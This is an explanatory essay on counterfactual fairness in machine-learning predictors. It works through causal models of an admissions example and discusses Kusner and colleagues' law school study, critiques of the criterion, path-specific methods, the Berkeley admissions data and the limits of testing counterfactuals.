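Our admissions model is at Level 3. Each higher level extracts more information from the record but relies on more assumptions that could be wrong.

Their algorithm, FairLearning, takes a causal model and a set of training records and works as follows:

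1. For each person in the data, draw several possible values of *U* from the probabilities that the model gives for someone with her features and attribute.
2. Make one copy of her record for each draw, and add the drawn value to it.
3. Fit a predictor whose only inputs are *U* and the observed non-descendants of *A*, choosing its parameters to make the total prediction error on the recorded outcomes as small as possible.
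4. For a new person, work out the probabilities of the possible values of *U* from her record, and report the average prediction.

If the fitted predictor were 60 + *U*, the algorithm would output (2/3) × 72 + (1/3) × 77, or about 73.7, in the earlier case where the office knows only that our applicant scored in the 60s.

The algorithm trains on the recorded outcome *Y*, even though *Y* may itself reflect discrimination. But the predictor can learn only the part of *Y* that its permitted inputs explain, which Kusner and colleagues describe as projecting *Y* into the space of fair decisions. The algorithm does not check the causal model, so if the model is wrong, the predictor may be unfair.

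### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues demonstrated the method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict students' first-year average grades from their race, sex, college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They trained the predictors on 80 percent of the students and tested them on the rest.

They believed that race and sex affect the exam score and both sets of grades, so they had no usable inputs at Level 1. Their Level 2 model has one hidden variable, *K*, which they call knowledge. *K* is independent of race and sex, and all three affect the exam score, the college grades and the first-year grade. They estimated each student's *K* from the data and used it as the only input to a predictor called Fair K.

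At Level 3, one regression predicts college grades from race and sex, and another predicts exam scores from the same two variables. Subtracting these predictions from a student's actual grades and exam score leaves two error terms, which are the inputs to a predictor called Fair Add. A student whose college grades are 0.4 points above the average for people of her race and sex gets an error term of about 0.4 for grades, whatever that average is.

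They compared these with two ordinary predictors, one that uses every variable and one that leaves out race and sex. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, college grades, exam score | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Error terms for grades and exam | 0.918 |

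The errors of the two fair predictors are only 5 to 6 percent higher than that of the full one. Silva notes that the data set has a low ratio of signal to noise. Even the full predictor is often far off, so there was little accuracy to lose. The increase in error could be much larger where the excluded information predicts the outcome well.

To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the survey, then used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex and with a different race or sex. For both ordinary predictors, the distribution of predicted grades shifted when race changed, though less for the unaware one. The distribution barely changed with sex, because sex had only a weak effect on grades and exam scores in the fitted model.

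The test simulated the students' counterfactual data with the same fitted model that produced Fair K, and never compared those data with real counterfactuals. It therefore shows that the ordinary predictors are unfair if that model is right. Kusner and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that researchers usually test causal methods on simulated data that fit the assumptions, to see how the methods perform with limited samples. That is a reasonable defense of the experiment as a test of an algorithm, but it doesn't give a law school any reason to believe the model.

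The name of the hidden variable can also mislead. Because *K* is assumed to be independent of race and sex, it can't include differences in students' knowledge that result from unequal schooling. If worse schools left one group knowing less law-relevant material, *K* would omit that gap even though it would show up in first-year exam results.

In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) object that the survey contains only people who reached law school. A model whose background variables are independent of sex implies that the men in the data, had they been born female, would have had the same distribution of grades and scores as the women in the data. But in the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been born female. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, if sex is random in the general population, no such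 model can give the right counterfactuals unless selection into the data meets a special balancing condition. They see no reason to expect this condition to hold for law school applicants.

They add the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who has it and still applies to law school is probably exceptional, yet a model of this kind would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognize her achievement. Suppose the disability never raises anyone's score, and two candidates have the same score but only one has the disability. Without the disability, she would have scored at least as high as the other candidate, so a sensible fair predictor ranks her at least as high.

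Silva is right about the definition, but his reply doesn't remove the selection problem. Suppose the disability lowers the score of everyone who has it by 10 points, and most of them are too discouraged to apply. The few who do apply are unusually able, so the average gap among applicants might be only 4 points. A model fitted to applicants would then raise a disabled candidate's 62 to 66, when the correct figure is 72.

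### Legitimate influences

Some effects of a protected attribute seem fair to use in a prediction. In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) imagines a transport department that tests people's driving ability, predicts their accident rates, and uses the predictions to issue licenses. A severe visual impairment makes people worse drivers, but it is also a disability and therefore a protected attribute. Few people would call the department unfair, but its predictions violate counterfactual fairness because it would have predicted a lower accident rate for a person with the impairment if they did not have it.

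Beigang proposes a weaker criterion, causal relevance fairness, which allows the attribute to affect the prediction as much as it affects the outcome, but no more. For example, if an impairment raises someone's risk of an accident from 5 to 30 percent, the department may raise its prediction by up to 25 percentage points. When the attribute has no effect on the outcome, the two criteria require the same thing.

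This works well in the driving case but fails in the bank case, where prejudiced employers make people in one group more likely to default. Group membership therefore affects the outcome, and causal relevance fairness would let the bank pass that whole effect on to the borrower. We can't distinguish poor eyesight from other people's prejudice by the size of the effect, because they differ in how they produce it.

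Defenders of counterfactual fairness have two other ways to allow the driving test. The department could decide that eyesight is not a protected attribute for this purpose, since the definition takes the list of protected attributes as given. Or it could use a path-specific version of the criterion, which lets a protected attribute affect the prediction through some causal paths but not others.

### Risks that remain real

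A related objection is that the counterfactual prediction may not help the person it is meant to protect. Silva considers this objection better motivated than the technical complaints. For example, a business owner may have customers who will avoid her shop because of her ethnicity. A fair predictor may rate her as highly as an owner who faces no prejudice, but she will still face it. If the bank lends her money and the business fails, she will be left with the debt. Likewise, the circumstances that lowered a student's entrance score may also make it harder for her to graduate.

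Silva answers that an applicant with a higher chance of failure is not certain to fail. A bank could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by the fair one. He also argues that institutions should share the burden of failure, such as by using public funds to cover part of a loan or making it easy to transfer between university programs. Kusner and colleagues suggest that fair lending might eventually weaken the prejudice itself by increasing the number of successful businesses owned by women, but they have no data to support this belief.

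Whether a counterfactually fair prediction helps a disadvantaged loan applicant depends on measures that a predictor can't supply. The prediction gives her a real opportunity when someone else bears part of the risk. Otherwise, a lender that relies on it alone may leave her worse off than if it had refused her the loan. In that case, she should at least see the ordinary forecast before she borrows.

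In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that knows only their race and test scores. The best admissions policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness admitted every applicant with the same probability, regardless of score. Another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

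If a change of race could have given an applicant any other test score, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. To see why, consider an applicant with the highest admission probability. Counterfactual fairness requires that probability to equal the average admission probability over all the scores the applicant might have had with a different race. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so the college must admit everyone of the other race at that highest rate. The rest of the applicant's own race must then be admitted at the same rate, because their probabilities must equal averages over the other race's rates.

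This result doesn't apply to our admissions model because changing *A* moves every score by exactly 10 points. The office could set a cutoff of 70 for applicants with *A* = 0 and 60 for those with *A* = 1, and changing an applicant's *A* would then never change the decision. Nilforoshan and colleagues allow for such cases but expect them to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores by different amounts.

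Silva generally responds to such complaints that counterfactual fairness only restricts the information a predictor may use. A college can still pursue diversity and other aims when it turns predictions into decisions, Silva argues, and nobody should expect the criterion alone to produce the best allocation. This is a reasonable answer to the point about diversity and graduation rates, but it is less convincing against the equal-probability result, where the criterion leaves the predictor no information to use.

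The result also shows a weakness at Level 2. The lemma covers a function of a student's true *K*, but Fair K has to use an estimate calculated from her race, sex, grades and exam score. In a Level 2 model, luck also affects the exam score, and her luck might have been different had her race been different. The school would then have calculated a different estimate, even though her true *K* was the same.

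### Causes of the protected attribute

When the protected attribute *A* is a person's race, their mother's race is one of its causes. A cause of *A* is not a descendant of *A*, so the lemma allows a predictor to use it. A lender could apparently satisfy the definition while discriminating against people because of their mothers' race.

Kusner and colleagues noticed this in 2017. They wrote that if it seems wrong, the chosen list of protected attributes is at fault, and that the list should typically be "closed under ancestral relationships", meaning that it also includes the causes of anything on it. In this example, the lender should protect the mother's race too. Fawkes and colleagues read the passage as an explicit requirement of counterfactual fairness. Their argument about selection relies on this requirement, because a closed list and independent background variables together make the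 model resemble a randomized trial.

Silva replies that closure was never a fundamental property of the criterion. He says the paragraph came out of a discussion with reviewers at the first conference they submitted the paper to, and he takes the blame for its confusing wording. Someone who sees nothing wrong with using a particular cause of *A* can leave it off the list.

The definition supports Silva, because it contains no condition on what causes *A*. A predictor can therefore satisfy the definition and still use information that most people would regard as a substitute for race. Whoever applies the definition has to decide which causes of each protected attribute also need protection.

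### Recent extensions

Several papers from 2026 adapt counterfactual fairness to settings the original work did not cover. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* measures how far a yes-or-no predictor is from meeting the criterion by how often its prediction changes in the counterfactual case. The positive switch rate is the proportion of people with an unfavorable prediction who would have had a favorable one, and the negative switch rate is the reverse. Separate rates show whether changing the attribute mostly helps or hurts.

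*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting an existing predictor of a numerical outcome, such as a grade, without retraining it. The method works at Level 2 but assumes that a student's ability can be recovered exactly from her record. In this setting, counterfactual fairness requires every group to have the same distribution of predictions among students of equal ability. The method ranks a student's prediction among those for members of her own group with the same ability, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and gives her the weighted average. The remaining unfairness has a proven upper bound that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

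Other work deals with systems that make a series of decisions about the same person. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* is motivated by a program that chose each week whether patients at risk of misusing opioids should get an automated call or a call from a counselor. At each step, the probability of each choice must stay the same under a different attribute, with the background variables and all past choices held fixed. A patient's reported pain can still change with the attribute. But if the system wrongly denied her a counselor in the first week, that denial stays fixed in later comparisons.

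The method estimates the counterfactual pain score by matching ranks. In the simplest case, a patient whose score is higher than 80 percent of her own group's scores gets the score at the same rank in the other group. This requires that a higher background value always produce a higher score, but background factors don't have to add a fixed amount to the score, as they do in our admissions model.

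Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, study a system that has to learn which actions are fair while it is already making decisions. The data show the result of each action for a person with their actual attribute, but never the result if that attribute had been different. Huh and colleagues construct two situations that produce identical data but in which different actions are fair. In at least one of them, the system's combined loss from poor results and unfair actions grows in proportion to the number of decisions, whatever the system does. If the observed results carry information about everything needed to calculate the counterfactual results, the loss can grow more slowly, roughly as the number of decisions to the power 2/3. They prove that no method can make it grow more slowly than this in the worst case.

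## Which effects of a protected attribute count as unfair?

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of a protected attribute on a prediction, whatever path it takes. Some effects look harmless, though, and the standard example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the fall of 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men who applied and about 35 percent of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel and two colleagues studied the case in 1975 and found no significant gap between men and women who had applied to the same department. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups disappears or reverses when we divide them into subgroups.

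Bickel and colleagues held department choice fixed in their comparison and concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination. Suppose a woman applied to a humanities department with few places but would have applied to a science department with many if she had been a man. She would have had a better chance of admission as a man, so the decision about her was not counterfactually fair, even if every committee ignored sex. We need a way to measure the effects separately before we can argue about which comparison matters.

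### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Department choice is a mediator, meaning a variable on a path between the attribute and the decision. In the admissions model, the test score *S* is a mediator between *A* and the decision score *D*. Let *S*(*a*) be the test score a person would get if we set *A* to *a*, and let *D*(*a*, *s*) be her decision score if we set *A* to *a* and the test score to *s*. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 conference paper reissued in 2013, defines three effects, where E stands for the average over the population:

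- **Controlled direct effect:** E[*D*(1, *s*)] − E[*D*(0, *s*)]. Everyone gets the same test score *s*, and only *A* changes.
- **Natural direct effect:** E[*D*(1, *S*(0))] − E[*D*(0, *S*(0))]. Each person keeps the test score she would get with *A* = 0, and *A* changes only in the office's own rule.
- **Natural indirect effect:** E[*D*(0, *S*(1))] − E[*D*(0, *S*(0))]. The office treats everyone as having *A* = 0, but each person gets the test score she would get with *A* = 1.

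Pearl gives an example where the controlled and natural direct effects differ. A patient takes aspirin only when she is on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on her is zero, because without the drug she takes no aspirin, and at that level of aspirin the drug does nothing. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if we fix her aspirin at an effective dose.

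*D*(1, *S*(0)) is a nested counterfactual, because it contains one supposition inside another. It describes an applicant who has *A* = 1 when the office reads her file but has the test score she would have got with *A* = 0. No one is ever in that position, but we can sometimes imagine an arrangement with the same result. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, compare it to a nicotine patch, whose wearer gets a smoker's nicotine but only a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. Pearl regards the natural direct effect as a literal translation of the test in *Carson*, where the employee's race changes and everything else stays the same.

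For our applicant, who has *U* = 12, the four combinations are:

| | Office treats her as *A* = 0 | Office treats her as *A* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test score as with *A* = 0 (72) | 72 | 69 |
| Test score as with *A* = 1 (62) | 62 | 59 |

The direct effect subtracts 3 points from 72 and the indirect effect subtracts another 10, which accounts for the whole 13-point gap.

The two effects add up to the total effect because the model is linear. Suppose instead that the office deducted the 3 points only from applicants with *A* = 1 who scored below 65. With a test score of 72 she would avoid the deduction, so her natural direct effect would be zero. Her indirect effect would still be −10 and her total effect −13, so neither the direct nor the indirect effect would account for the remaining 3 points. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the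 direct effect of the reverse change. Here, changing *A* from 1 back to 0 in the office's rule while keeping her score at 62 gains her 3 points, and −10 − 3 = −13. An auditor who measured only the direct effect of moving from *A* = 0 to *A* = 1 would miss the deduction she actually received.

A gap between groups can also include a part that the attribute does not cause. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, give the example of birthplace, which can predict a person's race because of past segregation and can also affect an algorithm's score. To put this in the admissions model, suppose that applicants with *A* = 1 more often come from a poor region, and that as a result their *U* averages −2 instead of 0. The spurious effect is the difference that would remain if we set everyone's *A* to 0:

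E[*D*₍*A*←0₎ | *A* = 1] − E[*D*₍*A*←0₎ | *A* = 0] = 58 − 60 = −2

*Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that spurious effects lie causally before the attribute, while direct and indirect effects lie after it. A predictor equal to 60 + *U* would therefore be counterfactually fair and still rate applicants with *A* = 1 two points lower on average. "Spurious" means only that *A* does not cause the difference. Applicants from the poor region still get lower scores, and someone may reasonably object to that.

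### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) classify variables instead of measuring effects. They call a variable resolving if the attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if some path runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If we accept department choice as resolving, Berkeley's decisions exhibit unresolved discrimination only if sex also affects admission directly or by some other path. They call this approach the skeptic's viewpoint because it treats every path as a problem until someone justifies it.

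They also describe a benevolent viewpoint, which accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. A proxy is a descendant of the attribute that we think should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name or the language she speaks at home. A predictor *R* exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy *P* if, for any two values *p* and *p*′,

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′))

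This definition uses an intervention on the proxy rather than on race or gender. Kilbertus and colleagues chose it because interventions on race or gender are hard to conceptualize, especially for one individual, and nobody could carry them out in a randomized trial. Changing the name on a form is much easier to understand. They add that the data often contain only an imperfect measurement of the attribute.

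Deleting a proxy from the inputs is enough when the proxy doesn't affect the other inputs. An applicant's name, for instance, presumably has no effect on her score in a machine-graded test. But suppose speaking another language at home lowers an applicant's essay score by 4 points. A predictor that used the essay score would pass on that effect even if language were not an input. Kilbertus and colleagues would keep language as an input and use it to add the 4 points back. The correction has to equal the causal effect of language. This may differ from the average gap in essay scores between language groups, because race can affect both language and essay scores.

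The corrected predictor can still depend on race, for example if race also lowers essay scores through worse schools. The benevolent criterion allows that effect unless someone labels schooling a proxy, while the skeptical criterion forbids it unless someone labels schooling or the essay a resolving variable. People who know equally little about a path will therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on where they place the burden of proof.

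Labeling a whole variable can also be too crude. Once we call a test score resolving, we treat every effect of the protected attribute that passes through it as fair, including any bias in the test. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that judging each path separately would be more thorough, but consider it tedious in practice.

### Removing effects along unfair paths

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along causal paths that we disallow, and they measure this effect with nested counterfactuals. In one of their examples, a construction company decides whom to hire. Gender can affect the decision directly, through the number of children an applicant has, or through a test of physical strength. They disallow the direct path and the path through children, but allow the path through the strength test because the job requires strength.

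Their method works as follows:

1. Choose the disallowed paths and a tolerable range for the effect along them.
2. Fit a model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the estimated effect within that range. The fitted model describes a hypothetical "fair world".
3. Make predictions in the fair world, averaging over the possible values of any variable whose distribution the method has altered.

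They tried this on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, with data from Broward County, Florida. For illustration, they allowed the path from race through prior convictions and disallowed the direct path. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to African-American along the direct path multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this figure between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent, while deleting race reduced it to 64.0 percent. Accuracy fell more, from 82 to 72 percent, in a data set on incomes, where they disallowed both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status.

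The averaging in step 3 explains some of that loss. In the construction example, the final prediction uses an applicant's gender and baseline characteristics but averages over possible results of the strength test, so a strong applicant's own result doesn't improve her prediction, even though the path through the test is allowed.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, want to keep that kind of information. They call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had the sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. To achieve this, they correct the variables that the unfair paths affect, removing only the part of each variable that came through those paths.

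An example from Nilforoshan and colleagues shows how this works. They imagine an admissions committee that accepts the effect of race on decisions through college preparation. The committee objects to the effect that reaches the test score in other ways, such as unequal access to test coaching or cultural bias in the questions. We can build this into the admissions model by adding a variable *M* for preparation and dividing the 10-point effect of *A* on the test score, again with invented numbers:

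*M* = 60 − 6*A* + *U*

*S* = *M* − 4*A*

*D* = *S* − 3*A*

The test score still equals 60 − 10*A* + *U*, so our applicant's score of 62 gives *U* = 12, and her preparation is 66. To remove the unfair effects, we set *A* to 0 in the equations for *S* and *D* but leave it at 1 in the equation for *M*. Her corrected test score and decision score are both 66. The procedure is abduction, action and prediction again, except that the action changes *A* only along certain arrows.

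If we object only to the office's deduction, her fair score is 62. If we object to every path, as counterfactual fairness does, it is 72. With a cutoff of 65, she is rejected under the narrowest standard and admitted under the other two.

The method can use an applicant's own record because it recovers her background variables, which requires correct equations as well as a correct graph. Loftus and colleagues suggest a related approach that estimates hidden variables from observed variables known to be fair along the relevant paths, then predicts from those hidden variables alone.

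Allowing some paths doesn't remove the conflict with other goals. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that path-specific fairness almost always leads to an admissions policy that does worse on both academic preparation and diversity than some policy without the constraint. A committee might still accept that loss if it thinks applicants have a claim against being judged by a biased test, but it should know about the loss when it chooses which paths to allow.

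### Dividing up an observed gap

The methods so far change predictions, whereas a formula published by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim in 2018 explains a gap that already exists. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains, the total disparity between two groups equals the spurious effect, plus the indirect effect, minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Zhang and Bareinboim average the direct and indirect effects over one group, here the people with *A* = 1. In the version of the admissions model with the poor region, applicants with *A* = 1 average 45 and the others average 60. The spurious effect is −2, the indirect effect is −10, and the reverse direct effect is +3, so the formula gives −2 − 10 − 3 = −15, which is the whole gap.

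Plečko and Bareinboim connect this arithmetic to discrimination law in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. They link the doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids using the protected attribute in a decision, to the direct effect. The doctrine of disparate impact covers rules that look neutral but harm a protected group. An employer can defend such a rule as a business necessity, for example because it measures a skill the job requires. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) relates the two doctrines to an older philosophical distinction between just procedures and just results.

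*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns the business necessity defense into a formal condition. Someone lists which of the direct, indirect and spurious effects count as business necessity, and every effect not on the list must be zero. If the list is empty, all three effects must be zero, so there is no gap and the predictor satisfies demographic parity.

Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the approach with a simplified model of Berkeley admissions in which 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to science departments. Those departments admit 80 percent of applicants, while arts and humanities departments admit 10 percent, and no department considers sex. Men are therefore admitted at a rate of 59 percent and women at 45 percent, and the whole 14-point gap is indirect. If men and women instead chose departments at the same rates, and every department gave men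 a 14-point advantage, the overall gap would be the same size but entirely direct.

### Testing the Berkeley data

At the real Berkeley, we know the admission rates within departments, so it may seem easy to tell these cases apart. If department choice and admission have no hidden common cause, the natural direct effect of being a woman is

Σ over *d* of [P(admitted | woman, *d*) − P(admitted | man, *d*)] × P(*d* | man)

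where *d* is a department. This average can hide something, because it can be zero when one department favors men and another favors women. Bhadane and colleagues therefore prefer to test whether sex makes a difference in any department. Bickel's data give no good evidence that it does, provided that there is no hidden common cause.

The statistician William Kruskal objected to that assumption in an exchange with Bickel. He showed that comparing men and women within departments would be misleading if a hidden factor, such as state of residence, influenced both where applicants apply and whether they get in. Technical skill could play the same role. Suppose half of the men who apply to a physics department are highly skilled, and the department admits 80 percent of them and 40 percent of the other men, or 60 percent of men overall. Suppose the only women who dare to apply are highly skilled,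 and the department admits 60 percent of them. The overall rates for men and women are equal, but a highly skilled woman has a 60 percent chance of admission, compared with 80 percent for a highly skilled man.

Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for such hidden factors. It uses two numbers for each department. The first is the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, or the same share for women if it is larger. The second is the corresponding figure for applicants the department rejected. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the two numbers cannot add up to more than 1.

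If everyone were sent to that department and sex had no direct effect, each person would be either admitted or rejected regardless of sex. The proportions would be the same among men and women, because nothing in the model makes their background variables differ. The share admitted would be at least as large as the first number, and the share rejected at least as large as the second. These shares add up to 1, so the two numbers can add up to at most 1.

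Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest departments, using a Bayesian method that drew a million possible sets of true rates given the data. None of these sets violated the condition. They conclude that the available data leave the fairness of the decisions "undecidable", because models with and without a direct effect of sex can fit the data.

Passing this test is weak evidence of fairness. The two numbers can add up to more than 1 only if the shares of men and women who apply to the same department also do, which is unlikely when applicants spread themselves over six departments. The committees could therefore have discriminated a good deal and still passed. The result undermines Bickel's case for clearing the committees but doesn't show that they discriminated, and it concerns only the direct effect. Better data on applicants' skills could help determine whether there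 was direct discrimination, but not whether the effect through department choice was fair.

### Who decides which paths are fair?

Our applicant's fair score was 62, 66 or 72. We calculated all three from the same equations and the same facts about her, and they differed only because we counted different paths as unfair. Nabi and Shpitser say that which paths are unfair depends on the setting. The strength test that they allow for construction workers would be inappropriate for accountants, although the graph could be identical. Even the direct path is sometimes considered acceptable. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a committee that considers race directly as part of an affirmative action policy but blocks its influence through biased tests, which is the reverse of how the Berkeley case is usually treated.

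Chiappa and Gillam write that the effect of gender through department choice at Berkeley "is not unfair", but they give no argument. Someone could reply that the university decides how many places to fund in each department. If it funded few places in the subjects that women chose, it was partly responsible for the gap, even if no committee treated women differently. Social pressure may also have kept women out of other subjects, though Berkeley's responsibility for that is less clear. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann dispute the Berkeley graph itself.

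Defenders of these methods can say that any approach requires such judgments, and that a labeled graph at least makes them visible. A critic can then say which arrow she thinks is missing or wrongly excused. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that causal models give engineers and legal experts a common language for this work. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that lenders publish a graph with its allowed and disallowed paths before they use a system, so that a lender can't claim after a complaint that its algorithm was really relying on education. Two experts independently labeled a graph for them and agreed fairly well, scoring 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are admissible, where 1 is perfect agreement.

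*Disparate Causes, pt. II*, a 2019 essay in the online magazine Phenomenal World, argues the opposite. Its example is Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school, who is to be compared with a white counterpart. The counterpart could have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there after adjusting for that school's racial gap in grades, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby after adjusting for the national gap. The essay argues that causal facts can't determine which counterpart is right, because the gaps are equally real, and that nobody thinks about racial equality in terms of such adjustments.

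The essay also argues that the method is circular. We accept the path labels if they produce results we already consider just, and change them if they don't. On this view, our judgments about outcomes determine the diagram, and the causal calculation only makes those judgments look technical. The dispute that matters, which is how much equality a school or labor market should achieve, goes undiscussed.

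The objection about Jamal's grades combines two problems. The first is whether to imagine him at a different school, which is a choice about causal paths, and the essay is right that data can't settle it. The second is how race affects his grades if we keep him at his own school. That is a factual question, and the school's average gap and the national gap are competing estimates of the answer, either of which could be wrong.

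The charge of circularity also seems too strong. People who saw only the overall Berkeley figures could reasonably suspect the admissions committees. Learning where women had applied gave them a reason to change their minds about the committees without changing their values. Causal information can give people such a reason whenever they agree about which paths are unfair but disagree about what happened. If they disagree about which paths are unfair, as they might about the university's funding of departments, the graph can only record each side's position.

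The danger the essay describes is greatest when one party chooses the labels. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested their proposal on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, measuring how often a decision would change if gender changed along the inadmissible paths. In one version, gender affected loans only through credit scores and debt. The measure was zero because those paths counted as admissible, although the lender approved 32 percent of men and 26 percent of women. In another version, the lender discriminated directly and the measure was 0.43, but it fell to 0.01 when they left the arrow from gender to the decision out of the graph. A lender that draws its own graph could therefore pass the audit by labeling a path admissible or leaving it out, so regulators and the people affected need a say in both the arrows and their labels.

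## Can data show that a counterfactual is right?

According to the admissions model, our applicant would have scored 72 on the test if *A* had been 0. Data can show that the model is wrong, for example if the average scores of the two groups do not differ by 10 points. But no data can confirm her score of 72, because other structural equations fit every observation and every possible experiment just as well and give her a different score.

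Let *S*₀ be the test score a person would get with *A* = 0, and *S*₁ the score the same person would get with *A* = 1. Suppose that across the population these two scores are jointly normal, with means of 60 and 50, a standard deviation of 10 each, and a correlation of *r*. Suppose also that *A* is independent of both, as it would be if someone assigned it by tossing a coin. Silva uses a model of this kind, in which each value of the attribute has its own background variable:

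*S* = 60 + *U*₀ if *A* = 0

*S* = 50 + *U*₁ if *A* = 1

The admissions model is the special case in which *U*₀ and *U*₁ are the same number for each person, so *r* = 1.

Our applicant has *A* = 1 and scored 62, which is 12 points above the mean of *S*₁. The usual formula for jointly normal variables gives her expected score with *A* = 0:

E[*S*₀ | *S*₁ = 62] = 60 + 12*r*

| Correlation *r* | Her expected score with *A* = 0 | Share of people who would score higher with *A* = 1 |
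|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0% |
| 0 | 60 | 24% |
| −1 | 48 | 31% |

If *r* is 1, whatever put her above average with *A* = 1 would have helped her just as much with *A* = 0. If *r* is 0, what helps in one case is unrelated to what helps in the other. Perhaps tutoring by a relative helps students with *A* = 1, while getting along with teachers helps those with *A* = 0, and students with one advantage are no more or less likely to have the other. If *r* is −1, the traits that help in one case hurt just as much in the other. This is hard to believe of a test score, but all three values of *r* fit the data equally well.

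An experiment that assigned *A* at random at birth would reveal the distribution of *S*₁ in one half of the population and of *S*₀ in the other, so it would show that *A* lowers the average score by 10 points. It would not reveal *r*, which describes how the two scores are related in the same person, because each person would have only one of them. We could test one patient both on and off a drug, if we assumed that nothing else about her had changed, but we cannot repeat a person's childhood with a different *A*.

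Kusner and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable" even with experimental data on every variable. Silva adds that the statistician Philip Dawid considers such assumptions metaphysical but accepts that some questions require them.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. When Silva discussed the applicant with a disability, he assumed that the disability never raises anyone's score. If *A* never raised anyone's score here, *r* would have to be 1, because any lower value means that some people would score higher with *A* = 1. Data could refute that assumption, for instance if a larger share of people with *A* = 1 than with *A* = 0 scored above 80, but could never confirm it. The case for 72 therefore has to come from what we know about schools and tests.

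### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

If data can't determine individual counterfactuals, it may be unclear what a counterfactually fair predictor achieves beyond equal distributions of predictions across groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that it achieves nothing more, and they offer two theorems, one for each direction of the equivalence.

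The first theorem states that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. It assumes that the background variables are independent of *A*, and the argument runs as follows:

1. If the predictor is counterfactually fair, setting *A* to 0 for everyone who has *A* = 1 would not change the distribution of their predictions.
2. Because *U* is independent of *A*, these people have the same mix of background values as people with *A* = 0. With *A* set to 0, they would get the same distribution of predictions that people with *A* = 0 actually get.
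3. The two groups' actual predictions therefore have the same distribution.

Fawkes and colleagues had proved the same result a few months earlier. The result does not hold without the independence assumption, and the predictor 60 + *U* is a counterexample in the version with the poor region. Silva points out that path-specific versions have no simple connection to parity either. For example, a committee that treats the effect of *A* on preparation as acceptable will accept a gap between the groups.

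The second theorem is that a trivial modification can make any predictor satisfying parity counterfactually fair. The proof relabels the predictor's output as the background variable *U* and defines a new predictor that outputs *U*. Parity makes *U* independent of *A*. Background variables stay fixed when *A* changes, so the new prediction does too.

A perverse predictor shows the problem with this. Suppose the office rates applicants with *A* = 0 by their test score *S*, and applicants with *A* = 1 by 110 − *S*, so the best of the latter get the lowest ratings. Both groups' ratings are normal with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so the predictor satisfies parity exactly. Our applicant gets 48. The theorem lets us call that 48 her background variable and declare the predictor counterfactually fair. But if *r* is 1, she would have scored 72 with *A* = 0, and the office would have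 rated her 72.

Silva describes the error as treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. His counterexample, which is more sensible than the perverse one, rates each person by how many standard deviations she is above her group's mean, which gives our applicant 1.2. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, but if *A* had been 0, her expected rating would have been 1.2*r*, which equals 1.2 only if *r* is 1.

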